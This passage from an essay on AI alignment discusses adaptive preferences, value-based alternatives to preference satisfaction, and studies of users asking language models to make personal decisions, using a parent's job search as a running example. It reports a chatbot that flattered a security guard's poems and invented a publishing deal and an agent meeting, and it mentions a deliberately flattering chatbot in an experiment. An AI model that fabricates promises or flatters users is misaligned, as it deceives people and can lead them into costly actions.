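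Many people may not share Enoch's suspicion of preferences formed under oppression. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues (2023) surveyed lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence. People often thought her attitudes had adapted to her situation, but they tended to see them as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Opinions varied with people's gender and politics, but not with the story's cultural setting.

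The survey can't establish whether the woman's choice was free, and people might judge a preference for part-time work differently. But it gives developers who train assistants on people's ratings reason for caution. If raters think this way, they may favour answers that take such a woman at her word, and perhaps answers that hold her responsible for what her partner does.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

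The decision example assumes that the assistant should satisfy the parent's preference, either the one she has or the one she would have had. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person would mean once her preferences change or conflict. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

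Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, much as a careers adviser aims to be a good adviser. If good advisers tell every parent about childcare subsidies, the assistant could do the same without estimating whether anyone's preference had adapted.

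That is an advantage, because the estimate is hard to make. But the people who negotiate the standards also have preferences shaped by their histories. In a town where nearly everyone believes that mothers belong at home, the negotiators might agree that a good adviser doesn't mention nurseries. Their agreement alone would not protect the parent from the custom that may have shaped her preference.

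*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how systems represent what people care about. It points out that a preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or by imagining what people would prefer with full information. The paper replies that someone must still decide what counts as a distortion or as full information, and preferences can't settle that.

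One proposal is to build "thick models of value", which would represent people's values and the reasons behind them as well as how people rank their options. For example, an assistant might ask someone who wants to be healthy what they mean by it, and learn that they care more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. It might also ask a parent why she wants short working hours, and learn whether she treasures the afternoons with her child or has stopped expecting anything better.

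Edelman and colleagues hope that such models could distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure. However, this has the same problem as other tests of endorsement, because the customs that shaped a preference may also have supplied the person's reasons for it. The approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Developers increasingly write down the values they want their systems to follow. Edelman and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, and Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. They object that such texts don't specify what values are or how they fit together, and so leave the model to interpret the values.

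The parent's request shows why that matters for any guideline on autonomy and wellbeing. A model instructed to respect her autonomy might send only the vacancies she asked for, or it might tell her about the subsidy so that she can make an informed choice. A model instructed to care about her wellbeing might leave her alone if she is content, or it might encourage her to reconsider a career. If the guideline didn't rank these aims, the model would end up ranking them itself.

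### Keeping other futures open

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made it all up. The guard printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office.

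The chatbot lied to the guard, but Ji argues that honest advice can also mislead people about large decisions. A recommendation can make one future look settled when a person can't yet know what living it would be like, or what she would come to value. She may then drift into it while feeling that she chose it. Ji calls this the "illusion of opting" and proposes three remedies:

- *Existential honesty*: the system should admit what it cannot predict and which values its advice assumes. It could tell the parent that part-time work would fit her present budget, but not that it would suit her best for the next ten years.
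- *Ecological rationality*: advice should take account of a person's circumstances, including who else she can ask and how well she could recover from a mistake.
- *Counterfactual reparation*: institutions should keep records of the assumptions behind advice, let people revisit it, and help them return to paths it led them away from.

Ji thinks disadvantaged people need these protections most, because they often have fewer trusted advisers and less room for error. In the decision example, this would make both kinds of mistake worse. If we double their penalties to 8 and 20 and keep the penalty for mentioning other options at 1, mentioning them is best when the probability is between 12.5% and 95%. So poverty may be a reason to offer someone more information, even when it isn't enough evidence to doubt what she says she wants.

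Ji argues philosophically and doesn't test whether these measures would help. Keeping better records, such as saving the reason for a request along with the request, would at least be easy to try. Helping the parent back into a career after ten years would be much harder and depend more on employers and the council than on the assistant.

### When people want to be told

Some users would rather have a decision than a list of options. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies how people bring subjective personal questions to language models. It distinguishes asking for a verdict, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", from asking for help in reaching one, such as by requesting a list of approaches. The parent's request for vacancies is neither, but "Should I go back to work full-time?" would be a request for a verdict.

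Cheng and colleagues analysed about 140,000 messages from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories. Among messages about subjective personal matters, the odds that a participant was asking the model for a judgement, a decision or a personal message rose by about 40% a year. Such requests did not grow as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing.

Participants often failed to notice this habit. Asking the model to decide was their most common use overall, but it came third in their own rankings, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to rely on AI less in this way. One said that under stress, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me." A parent short of money and time might do the same, so her request for a verdict is weak evidence that she would want one on reflection.

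When asked how an AI system should answer personal questions, 24 participants wanted direction and support for their own judgement equally, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. The participants were regular users willing to have software analyse their chats, so other people may feel differently.

Arguing with users may not make them more independent either. Cheng and colleagues also examined a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people each used a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Requests for verdicts and similar help made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that an assistant should push back whenever a parent asks for part-time work.

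Developers can train models to give fewer verdicts, but users may not prefer the result. Cheng and colleagues showed people pairs of answers, one that gave a judgement and one that left more of the thinking to the user. People chose the less directive answer 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. The 53% figure is not clearly different from chance, and the study did not follow what people did with the advice. Still, the answer people favoured changed with the question, so a developer who asks only which answer people like may train an assistant to decide for users.
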